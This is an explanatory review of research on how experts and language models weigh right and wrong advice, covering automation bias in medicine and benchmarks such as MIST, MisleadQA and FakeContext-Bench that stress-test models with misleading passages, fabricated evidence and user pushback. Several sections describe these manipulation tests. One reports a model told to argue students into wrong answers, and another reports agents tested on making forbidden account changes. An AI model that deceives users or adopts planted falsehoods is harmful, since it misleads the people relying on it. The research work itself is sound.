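Zhang (2023), in *Taking Advice from ChatGPT*, gave 118 students multiple-choice questions on 25 subjects, with advice from a GPT-3.5 model labelled either an "AI chatbot" or an "expert". The students saw the correct answer after each question, so Zhang could track how the adviser's mistakes affected the weight they gave its advice. The label made no significant difference to that weight, but students gave more weight to an adviser with a better record. When a student's estimated belief in the adviser's accuracy rose by 10 points, the weight rose by 6.0 points for the chatbot and 5.1 for the expert, a difference well within the margin of error. Students still gave the advice less than half the weight it deserved, and would have scored higher by trusting it more.

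Giving up on a program that makes mistakes can also be the right decision. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026), 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and drafted AI agents as teammates for two tournaments. In one part of the game, an agent could answer for its team unless the team muted it. Given the start of a question about a large-headed man in a multicoloured top hat, one agent answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and the team asked to mute the agent for the rest of the game.

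The agents got 29.4% of their answers wrong in this part of the game, compared with 20.0% for the people, so the teams had some reason to mute them, even though muting looks like algorithm aversion. The researchers estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points by muting the agents than they would have by leaving them on. Teams usually muted the agents later than a player with perfect foresight would have, but one strong team muted too much and lost correct answers.

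### Expertise and the belief that one has it

Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people respond to an AI adviser that sometimes gives no advice. They gave 455 people eight personal-finance decisions, such as which credit card to choose. The AI gave one group sound advice on every decision. It gave the other group sound advice on six decisions and displayed "No advice available" on the other two, which the researchers picked at random.

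The "experts" in this study are the 115 participants who rated their own financial skills most highly. They did not need a qualification or a job in finance. The effect of abstention also did not depend on how accurate people's first answers were. The results therefore concern people who believe they are experts, and may not hold for financial advisers.

When the AI always gave advice, these self-rated experts switched to its recommendation in 38.2% of the last two decisions, compared with 73.4% for everyone else. When it had sometimes abstained, the self-rated experts switched in 53.3% and the others in 68.1%. The rise among self-rated experts differed reliably from the change among the others, whose small fall could be due to chance.

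Every decision had two good options, and if someone had already picked one, the AI recommended the other. Refusing did no harm, so the rates above are not correction rates. Decisions that self-rated experts first got wrong give clearer evidence. When the AI always gave advice, these experts accepted its correction 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, although it had never given them bad advice. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance rose from 60.6% to 67.2%. These groups are small, and the decline under constant advice falls just short of statistical significance.

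Wolczynski and colleagues think that people who trust their own judgement get tired of weighing it against the AI's. Self-rated experts reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice, but the lower effort accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, and the rest is still unexplained.

### Whether discounting protects experts

An expert who discounts all advice equally will be misled less often but will also miss corrections. In the earlier invented example, the program is right on 20 of its 30 disagreements with the dermatologist. If the dermatologist accepts its answer on a random 9 of the 30 (30%), the score is 73 out of 100, compared with 80 for always following the program. Discounting prevents 7 mistakes but also blocks 14 corrections.

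In another part of the trivia tournaments, the researchers recorded real experts' answers before and after advice. Each team agreed on an answer, saw two AI agents' answers, explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best. Across 1,440 questions, the teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%.

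Gor and colleagues report that when a team's first answer was wrong and an agent had the right one, the team missed the chance to be helped 3.9% of the time. Teams were misled in 1.7% of the cases where their first answer was right. These rates vary greatly with the team's confidence in its first answer.

| Team's first answer | Missed chances to be helped | Misled when right |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 16.9% of 178 | 1.3% of 632 |
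| Unsure | 1.1% of 820 | 8.8% of 34 |
| All | 3.9% of 998 | 1.7% of 666 |

The two totals add up to more than the 1,440 questions, although no question can belong to both, so the rates are approximate.

Confident teams were rarely misled, but they missed helpful advice about 15 times as often as unsure teams did. In signal-detection terms, confident teams were much more reluctant to accept advice (c was 0.6, compared with −0.5 for unsure teams) but no better at telling good advice from bad (d′ was about 3.2, compared with 3.6). These values are rough because unsure teams were misled only three times.

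Some of that reluctance was reasonable. By the counts in the table, about 78% of confident first answers were right, compared with 4% of unsure ones, and an ideal observer would also need stronger evidence to abandon an answer with a 78% chance of being right. The overall figure of 3.9% is low in large part because teams had no firm answer on many questions, so it doesn't show that experts in general accept good advice so readily.

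The other overall figure, the 1.7% misled rate, also needs care, because at least one agent agreed with the team in 604 of the 666 cases where the team was right. In the other 62, the misled rate was 12.9%. In 31 cases, one agent backed the team's wrong answer even though the other had the right one, and teams missed the right answer 64.5% of the time. These cases account for about half of all the missed chances, so the teams' main problem was too much trust in an agent that agreed with them, more than a general dislike of advice.

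Being better at trivia did not make teams better at using advice. Some strong teams rejected too much advice and some weak teams accepted too much, while teams in the middle had the best balance. Teams did best when they could check the agents' answers against what they knew. When the agents disagreed and teams used their own knowledge to revise their answers, they were right about nine times in ten. When they relied on the agents' stated confidence instead, they were right little more than half the time.

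## When experts follow wrong automated advice

Experts can also make the opposite error and follow a machine's wrong answer. Researchers first described this tendency, called automation bias, in aviation and later found it in medicine, where most of the evidence on experts comes from.

### Errors of commission and omission

Automation bias leads to commission errors, where someone acts on a wrong recommendation, and omission errors, where someone misses a problem that the aid did not flag. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review gives an example of a commission error. Every pilot who received a false automated alert to shut off an engine did so, although the same pilots told an interviewer that they would only reduce its power.

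Errors of omission are harder to see because the aid gives no answer to accept or reject. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers looked less often and more briefly when the AI had missed a cancer, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it shows why detecting this kind of harm requires a comparison with unaided reading, not just a count of accepted recommendations.

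### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitor automation worst when they are doing other tasks at the same time and when the automation has been consistently reliable. Both experts and beginners had this problem, and practice did not remove it. Kate Goddard and colleagues' 2012 review of automation bias adds inexperience, low confidence in one's own ability, heavy workload and lack of time as risk factors. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says that clinicians are least likely to catch errors when they are at the end of a shift, juggling several tasks and using a system that is usually right.

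The more accurate an automated aid is, the fewer errors a doctor finds by checking it. A doctor who checks every case can find about one error per ten checks if the aid is wrong in 10% of cases, but only one per hundred if it is wrong in 1%. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* notes that highly accurate automation increases automation bias, making clinicians less able to detect the errors that remain. The more accurate aid can still be safer. For example, if doctors caught half the errors at the 10% error rate but only a tenth at the 1% rate, they would miss 5 errors per 100 cases at the higher rate and 0.9 at the lower.

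Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that people defer more to a machine's answer the harder it is to confirm independently. But the prescribing paper cites studies in which people followed wrong advice even after opening the information that would have shown it was wrong.

### The mammography experiment

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms each. The radiologists gave every case a BI-RADS category, a standard score for how suspicious a breast image looks. With each case they saw a suggested category that they believed came from an AI system, but the researchers were simulating the system. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which gave the supposed system a good record, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

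| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The inexperienced readers had worked in the field for five months on average, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The very experienced readers averaged more than 15 years, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). When the suggestions were correct, the two groups' scores were less than 3 points apart, so a test without wrong suggestions would have made them look almost equally capable. When the suggestions were wrong, the very experienced readers got between five and six of the 12 cases right on average, and the inexperienced readers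 got between two and three.

The inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high. Their average score on the researchers' measure of this bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for very experienced readers. In a clinic, scores that are too high lead to unnecessary tests and biopsies.

The radiologists never read the cases without a suggestion, so these figures are not misled rates. The differences in the table combine any gain from right suggestions with any loss from wrong ones. Sánchez adds that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that the radiologists' answers had no consequences. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that experienced radiologists can be misled, but not of how often this happens in practice.

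*Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a lower figure from routine care. In a study of heart tracings that a machine had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) recorded physicians' answers before and after advice, so their results give both a correction rate and a misled rate. They built CORA, a system that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has a language model answer a question and cite the passages it used. The model in this experiment was Llama-4 Scout, an older open-weight model.

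Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice dermatology questions, giving 736 decisions. Only three of the physicians were still residents, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after residency. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer with its citations and judged whether each cited passage supported that answer. They could then keep or change their first answer. Nobody told them whether CORA was right.

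The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, 17 of them after wrong advice. The correction rate was 64.3% and the misled rate was 35.4%. Both rates depended heavily on whether the physician thought at least one citation supported CORA's answer.

| Physician's view of the citations | Wrong answers corrected after right advice | Right answers lost after wrong advice |
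|---|---|---|
| At least one supports the answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 15 of 23 (65.2%) |
| None supports the answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 2 of 25 (8.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 17 of 48 (35.4%) |

Physicians resisted wrong advice in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when they saw no support for it, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when they thought a citation backed it.

A signal-detection analysis suggests that the physicians as a group could tell right advice from wrong to some extent (d′ of about 0.7) and had no overall leaning toward accepting or rejecting it (c of about 0). Apparent support for the advice mainly made them more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong (c was −0.6 when they saw support and 0.9 when they did not). They also seemed worse at telling right advice from wrong when they saw support (d′ of 0.3, compared with 1.0), but the 1.0 depends on just two misled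 answers.

Relying on the citations was sensible on average, since CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support in the citations and 65.8% of the others. But a passage can discuss the right disease or drug without containing the fact needed to answer the question. Chanda and colleagues argue that such a citation may be more dangerous than none, because it makes a wrong answer look verified.

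Their data do not fully support that argument. The two resistance figures come from 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower one runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. The experiment had no group that saw the same answers without citations, so it cannot show that the citations changed anyone's mind.

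### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

A randomised trial from the summer of 2025 comes closer to showing cause. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, reports that 44 physicians in Pakistan were given 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from the language model GPT-4o. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants chose to consult the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

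The physicians with unaltered advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with flawed advice. The difference after adjustment was 18.3 percentage points. On a broader score of reasoning quality, the adjusted difference was 14.0 points. These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the cases in the flawed group had no inserted error. If the difference came entirely from the cases with errors, wrong advice lowered the rate of right diagnoses in those cases by about 37 percentage points.

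Everyone in the trial had taken the course, so the results do not show that it was useless. Both groups also had advice, so the trial does not show how far physicians fell below their unaided level. Liu and colleagues cite a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which wrong AI recommendations reduced their accuracy to well below what they achieved without help.

Wrong advice can also mislead experts when they believe it comes from a person. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. Sánchez reports that the physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent under both labels. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be a general difficulty in rejecting plausible advice when a case is uncertain.

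### Whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people learn from experience to resist a bad adviser. Psychology undergraduates answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In one experiment, the model was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all of them. The fifth was the question that the student had answered correctly with the most confidence. The model always argued for a wrong answer to it, so the share of students who accepted that answer is a misled rate.

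| After each question | Misled after four right answers | Misled after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Student learns the correct answer | 67% | 21% |
| Student does not learn it | 38% | 48% |

Students who were told the correct answers adjusted their trust to the model's record. They were less likely to follow wrong advice from a model that had been wrong before, but more likely to follow it from one that had been right. A reliable aid poses the same danger to clinicians. Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference (38% versus 48%).

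The students' initial confidence also mattered. In two earlier experiments, they were unsure about the final question. They switched to the model's answer 61% of the time even after seeing it make four errors in a row, and 89% of the time if they had received no feedback. The rate expected by chance was about 40%. Across the first two experiments, reliance was high from the start and fell only when students saw evidence of errors.

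The model's arguments also influenced students. In the experiment shown in the table, conversations persuaded 42% of students overall, while a bare statement of the model's answer persuaded 17%. Students who recognised that a model was often wrong could not tell whether it was mistaken or had been instructed to mislead them. Given feedback, they could judge its competence but not its honesty, and epistemic vigilance requires judging both.

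These students were not experts, and the model was trying to persuade them. But when they got no feedback, their situation resembled that of many professionals, who may not learn the correct diagnosis for months, if ever.

### What expertise buys

Experience reduces the influence of wrong advice in most of these studies, though by very different amounts. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* compared how nine readers, three at each of three experience levels, checked brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) with and without AI. In ten of the 20 cases, the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable 19 times out of 30 without the AI and 7 times with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. This is weak evidence that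 very experienced readers are immune, because the groups were so small and changes in opposite directions could cancel out.

Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar contrast among 20 radiology residents. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk that was either reasonable or badly wrong. Residents in their first three years chose the right management in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was reasonable, but in 45.3% when it was wrong. The rate was almost the same for residents in their last two years, at 90.7% with reasonable estimates and 89.3% with wrong ones.

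The residents' ratings of the AI suggest how the senior group avoided being misled. On a scale from 1 to 5, the senior residents' median confidence in the estimate was 5 when it was reasonable and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for the junior residents. The seniors trusted the AI's good estimates more than the juniors did, so they were not distrustful of AI in general. They could tell when an estimate did not fit the findings in the report.

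This may also explain why the very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did so much worse. The residents worked from written descriptions of the findings, and the wrong estimates differed from the reasonable ones by at least 33 percentage points. The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had to interpret the images themselves, and the right category can be hard to judge. Expertise protects people from wrong advice as far as it lets them check the advice, so it helps less when even an expert is unsure.

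A bad aid can also harm experts' performance more than that of less skilled people. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* summarises Povyakalo and colleagues' analysis of 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without an older computer aid. With the aid, sensitivity to the easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 weaker readers, while sensitivity to the harder cancers fell by 14.5 points among the six best readers. When the aid misses a difficult cancer, it can mislead a top reader who would have found it alone, but it makes no difference to a weaker reader who would have missed it anyway.

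### Why experts both under-use and over-use advice

Physicians can also make too little use of good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with their usual resources, and half of them could also use GPT-4. Their median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The physicians evidently failed to use much of what the model could have given them. The researchers suggest that the physicians wrote poor prompts or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impressions, but the trial did not test either explanation.

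Physicians were more receptive in *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025). Another 50 physicians watched a video of a patient with possible heart disease and answered four multiple-choice questions, revising each answer after advice from GPT-4. Average accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in the group that saw a white male patient and from 63% to 80% in the group that saw a Black female patient. Most of the gain came on the first question, which only 12% of physicians had answered correctly alone. On that question, everyone saw a prepared response to it. In the 2024 trial, by contrast, the physicians had to decide what to ask and then work the reply into an open-ended diagnosis. A ready answer to a narrow question is easier to adopt, which is harmful when the answer is wrong.

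Confidence in the first answer is another likely reason. In Gor and colleagues' trivia tournaments, confident teams missed far more helpful advice than unsure ones, and Jones and colleagues' students were harder to persuade when they had been more confident. An expert may therefore refuse a good correction on a familiar case but accept a bad one on a hard case from a usually reliable aid. Confidence, a good record and a relevant-looking citation are reasonable grounds for deciding how much to trust advice, but none shows whether a particular answer is right.

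In the same session, the physicians who used CORA gave up 17 right answers after wrong advice and rejected right advice that would have corrected 61 of their wrong answers. CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, compared with 82.6% for the physicians' final answers, so they would have scored higher as a group by always copying it. Even where physicians saw no supporting citation, CORA was right in 50 of the 75 cases in which exactly one of CORA's answer and the physician's first answer was right. A general warning to trust CORA less might have saved some of the 17 right answers, but it might also have led physicians to reject more right advice. Whether the warning would be worthwhile depends on how much each kind of error harms patients, which a multiple-choice test cannot measure.

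## How often misleading context overturns a model's right answers

Language models also give up right answers when given wrong advice. In August 2026, Sun and colleagues published scores on their MIST test for 23 models. All of them were less accurate with misleading context than with none, by an average of 17.1 percentage points.

### Scores on MIST

The table shows the seven commercial models in the comparison.

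| Model | No context | Misleading | Correct | Misled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96.0% | 86.1% | 98.5% | 10.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.0% | 84.7% | 97.9% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 84.5% | 98.8% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.1% | 80.4% | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 93.8% | 76.6% | 97.4% | 19.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.5% | 73.1% | 98.6% | 24.6% |
| Seed 1.8 | 93.3% | 56.7% | 98.1% | 39.7% |

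These models score almost equally well without context, but misleading context overturns right answers from Seed 1.8, made by the Chinese company ByteDance, nearly four times as often as those from GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.7 scores slightly higher than Opus 4.8 without context, but its misled rate is twice as high. Correct context raised every model's score, so none of them simply ignores the context it is given.

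Some of these right answers might have turned wrong on a second attempt anyway, and the scores with irrelevant context put a rough limit on how many. GPT-5.5 got 39 of the 1,000 questions wrong with irrelevant context. Even if it had answered all 39 correctly without context, they would make up 4.1% of its 960 right answers. The wrong suggestions therefore probably account for at least 6 of the 10.5 points. By the same calculation, chance accounts for at most 7 of Seed 1.8's 39.7 points.

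Misleading context overturned 0.7% of GPT-5.5's right answers on questions with a numerical answer, 10.0% on multiple-choice questions and 26.4% on yes-or-no questions. A likely reason is that a model can check a suggested number by doing the calculation, whereas many yes-or-no questions depend on facts that it can only recall. GPT-5.5 kept all its right answers when the wrong suggestion appeared as the user's own belief, so testing only for sycophancy would have missed its errors.

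Newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, have come out since, but nobody appears to have published MIST scores for them.

### True passages that do not apply

A passage can mislead a model without being false. If the question is what California's minimum wage was on 1 January 2015, a passage that correctly gives the 2016 wage supports a wrong answer. Search engines often return passages like this.

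In *MISLEADQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared true but misleading passages with false ones. Each of their 959 multiple-choice questions comes with a correct passage, a true passage about a different time, place or entity that suggests a wrong answer, and a false passage that gives that same answer for the case in question. They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows how often the models switched from a right answer to the wrong one that the passage suggested.

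| Passages in the prompt | True but about another case | False |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading passage alone | 29.3% | 75.4% |
| Correct passage, then misleading one | 0.5% | 3.9% |
| Misleading passage, then correct one | 1.4% | 38.1% |

The 29.3% is clearer evidence of poor judgement than the 75.4%. The models answered only 40% to 53% of the questions correctly without a passage, so a model with no reason to doubt the source would usually do better to follow a passage that directly answers the question. But the true passages state the year, place or entity they describe, so a careful reader can see that they do not apply.

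One model, OLMo-2-13B, raises the average for inapplicable passages to 29.3%. It followed them 72.8% of the time, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. Lucky guesses also raise the rates for both inapplicable and false passages, because a guessed answer is easily overturned. On a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. This reduced the rate for inapplicable passages from 27.7% to 18.4% and the rate for false ones from 71.1% to 55.3%.

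Models often failed to notice the mismatch. They correctly judged in 62.4% of cases that the true passage did not apply. Even on the questions where they judged the passage correctly, they chose the suggested answer 20.3% of the time. They made these judgments in a separate request, so they may not have made the same check while answering.

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated errors from inapplicable passages, which do not contradict it. When the correct passage was paired with a false one, whichever came first had far more influence, which is a risk for systems that list search results by rank. However, both passages came after the question, so the first was also closest to it, and the effect could come from being first or from being closest.

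Telling the models to use only applicable passages, and otherwise to abstain, roughly halved the errors from inapplicable passages, to 15.1%. But the models abstained, as instructed, on 77.9% of these questions, and their share of right answers fell from 56.8% to 7.0%.

### Bare answers, evidence and worked examples

A bare assertion can sway a model more than fabricated evidence does. In *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) added one sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. The sentence either gave fabricated clinical evidence for a wrong option or simply asserted that the option was right. GPT-5.4 chose that option 21% of the time after the evidence and 49% of the time after the assertion. Two open-weight models also followed the assertion more often, by 10 and 19 points. These figures include questions the models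 would have got wrong anyway, so they don't measure how often the added sentence overturned a right answer.

Fabricated evidence may be less effective because it gives the model a specific claim to check against its medical knowledge, although the experiment did not test this. Jones and colleagues found the opposite pattern in students, who were persuaded more often by a conversation than by a bare statement. The comparison is loose because the model could respond to the students' objections, while the medical evidence was a single fixed sentence.

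The influence of a bare assertion is also harder to detect from the model's response. On a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's visible responses did not mention the assertion, and 61% of those responses had adopted the wrong option. For fabricated evidence, 52% of responses did not mention it, but only 2% of those had adopted the wrong option. A clinician who saw only the response would often not know that something in the record had changed the answer.

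Worked examples of a false theory mislead models more than a statement of it does in *FakeContext-Bench*, a test of 3,500 questions that Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) introduce in *When Context Misleads*. Each prompt states a false theory about a subject such as physics or history and gives several examples that apply it consistently. The model must then answer a new question factually. For Qwen3 models that had completed only the first stage of training, removing the examples raised the share of factual answers by an average of 29.8 percentage points, while removing only the statement raised it by 7.5.

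Among the newer commercial and open-weight models, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the factual answer in 55.1% of the responses that matched either the facts or the theory, Kimi K3 in 44.8% and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 13.6%. These scores probably overstate how gullible the models are, because a model might follow the examples after misreading the task, without believing the theory. Examples in a prompt normally show what kind of answer the user wants, and the prompts in this test only hint that the theory is, for example, one person's private idea. By design, they never call it false.

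### Wrong directions with the map in view

Navigation tasks test whether a model follows bad advice when it has everything it needs to ignore that advice. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) had models move step by step through 96 maps, looking for the location with the highest reward. In some runs, the prompt at every step included a route to a location with a lower reward. A model could follow that whole route and still have enough moves left to reach the highest-reward location.

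When every connection and reward was visible, the model Command A reached the target in 136 of 192 runs without directions and in 100 with wrong ones, a drop of 18.75 percentage points. GPT-4.1-mini fell from 153 to 127, a drop of 13.54 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the target in 9 runs without directions and 11 with wrong ones, but more than 90% of its runs ended when a response hit the length limit, so these counts are not evidence that it resisted the advice.

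The effect of wrong directions depended on how they began. When they left the start in a different direction from the right route, success fell by 44.8 points for Command A and 34.4 for GPT-4.1-mini. When both routes began the same way, the wrong directions raised success by 7.3 points for each model, perhaps because they gave the model a useful start. The two groups contained different maps, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

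The runs with a hidden map show why a test needs a condition without advice. GPT-4.1-mini reached the target in 192 of 192 runs with right directions, 38 with wrong directions and 31 with no directions. The wrong directions did not lower its success, so the whole gap between the first two results came from how much the right directions helped. Without the runs that had no directions, that gap would have looked like severe harm from the wrong ones.

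### How models revise an answer

Kumaran and colleagues compared how far advice moves a model's confidence in its first answer with how far it would move an ideal observer's. They mostly tested Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, on questions with two options. When the model's first answer was hidden from it, opposing advice moved its confidence 2.58 times as far as the ideal observer's, while supporting advice moved it about 1.1 times as far.

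If the prompt gave the adviser's accuracy as 70%, an ideal observer would switch answers whenever its confidence in its first answer was below 70%, but Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 96%. Even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance, Gemma usually switched if its confidence was below 77%. The advice didn't cause every change, because Gemma also changed about one answer in eight when the adviser's answer was blanked out.

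Showing the model its own first answer reduced how often it switched after opposing advice, from 85.0% when the answer was hidden to 39.2%. Its confidence in the answer also rose by about 21 percentage points, although seeing the answer gave it no new evidence. When the researchers replaced the displayed answer with an obviously wrong one, the model usually corrected it, so it was not merely copying. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the displayed answer to a different model.

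People usually give advice too little weight, and Gemma resembles them only when it can see its own answer. Trouche and colleagues' participants also stayed with whichever number they believed was theirs, even when the researchers had swapped the labels. In both experiments, the response to advice depended on whose answer it appeared to be. When its answer was hidden, Gemma reacted far too strongly to disagreement, the opposite of the typical human error. The sizes of the model's error and the human error cannot be compared, because one study measured confidence in a choice and the other measured movement in a numerical estimate.

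The model's two errors partly cancel out. After the model received opposing advice, its confidence averaged 30 points too low when its answer was hidden and 9 points too high when the answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues found the same overreaction to disagreement in the larger Gemma 3 27B and in GPT-4o. All of these models are now well behind the best.

### Whether models are easier to mislead than to correct

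Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) conclude in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* that wrong advice influences models more than right advice does. Four open-weight models answered 2,500 questions, then saw answers from six simulated peers and could revise their own. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) used the same questions with six models, but replaced the peers with six lines that stated an answer without naming a speaker.

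| What the model saw before its final answer | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Six peers who disagreed | 15.6% | 32.7% |
| Six peers who agreed | 62.9% | 51.5% |
| A request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| The same answer stated six times | 66.5% | 63.1% |

In the second and fourth rows, the answer in the prompt was wrong for the losses and right for the corrections.

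Unanimous wrong peers raised the losses by 47 points compared with peers who disagreed, while unanimous right peers raised the corrections by only 19. Part of this gap comes from the baseline. When the peers disagreed, three gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the right answer already had the most support. This would keep baseline losses low and baseline corrections high. Qu and colleagues also point out that the questions a model first got wrong were probably harder, and that the peers gave no reasons that might have helped.

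In Hu and Qu's results, a repeated answer raised both losses and corrections by about 56 points compared with a plain request to double-check. The two increases were similar even though the repeated wrong answer was always the error the model already considered most likely, which favoured misleading it. The models followed a repeated answer about equally often whether it was right or wrong, which corresponds to a d′ of about zero. Their main problem is therefore poor discrimination between right and wrong answers, more than any special weakness for wrong ones.

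Even when the six lines repeated a right answer that the model had just given, the model changed to a wrong one 25.7% of the time. All the models had 9 billion parameters or fewer, and their responses to peers varied widely. Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers more than 95% of the time, whether they were right or wrong, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned 18.4% of its right answers and corrected 5.0% of its wrong ones.

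### Telling correction from manipulation

More capable models can discriminate at least to some extent. In Basta and colleagues' experiment, a simulated user disputed a model's answer by disagreeing, claiming authority, repeating the demand or citing a textbook. GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro gave up a right answer in at most 25% of these conversations, with d′ between 1.5 and 1.8. The three Ministral models gave up right answers in 53% to 81% of conversations and DeepSeek-V3.2 in 55% to 97%, with d′ below 0.9.

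Citing a textbook made five of the seven models more likely to give way and four of them worse at telling right challenges from wrong ones. The citation named a book but not its contents, so the model had nothing to check. The researchers cited real books when the user was right and invented ones when the user was wrong. A model that recognised the real titles could have used them as a clue, but these four did worse with citations than without.

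Stronger wording did little to make the models concede more often. The GPT-6 models conceded less often as the claims became more forceful, and almost every model was most likely to concede at the first challenge.

How often a model gave up right answers did not predict whether it would take a forbidden action on request. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change a user's account only after the system had verified the user. Five of the seven never made a change without verification, including Llama 3.3 70B, which had abandoned right answers almost every time a user challenged it. The agents could check the system's report on verification, while a disputed exam question usually offers no such clear fact to check. Testing whether a model keeps its right answers therefore cannot replace testing whether it refuses forbidden actions, or the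 reverse.

### Whether larger models resist better

Findings conflict on whether larger models are less likely to follow misleading context, sometimes within the same model family. The table shows how often a smaller and a larger model followed wrong context. Each test uses its own measure, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

| Test | Models, by billions of parameters | Smaller | Larger |
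|---|---|---|---|
| MIST | Qwen2.5, 1.5 and 7 | 51.7% | 20.1% |
| Medical questions, bare assertion | R1-Distill, 14, and gpt-oss, 120 | 73% | 62% |
| MisleadQA, false passage | Qwen3, 8 and 32 | 63.7% | 85.4% |
| FakeContext-Bench | Qwen3, 0.6 and 14 | 72.4% | 75.9% |

Larger Qwen2.5 models do better than smaller ones on MIST, but when Hu and Qu tested the same models, the larger ones lost more right answers. The difference may come from whether a model can reason before it answers. MIST lets a model write out its working first, and the medical test used models that reason at length. Hu and Qu instead took the model's most probable option letter without letting it reason first, and MisleadQA allowed only a single letter. A more capable model has a better chance of finding the error if it can work through the question, but if it has to answer at once, its greater skill at using what is in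 the prompt may make it more likely to be misled.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly across model sizes, but it is supported by Qu and colleagues' finding that models asked to reason step by step gave up fewer right answers when their peers unanimously gave a wrong one. The FakeContext-Bench results fit the explanation less well, though the decline is only 3.5 points over a more than twentyfold increase in model size. Larger models are also better at learning a rule from examples, and this test penalises models for doing so.

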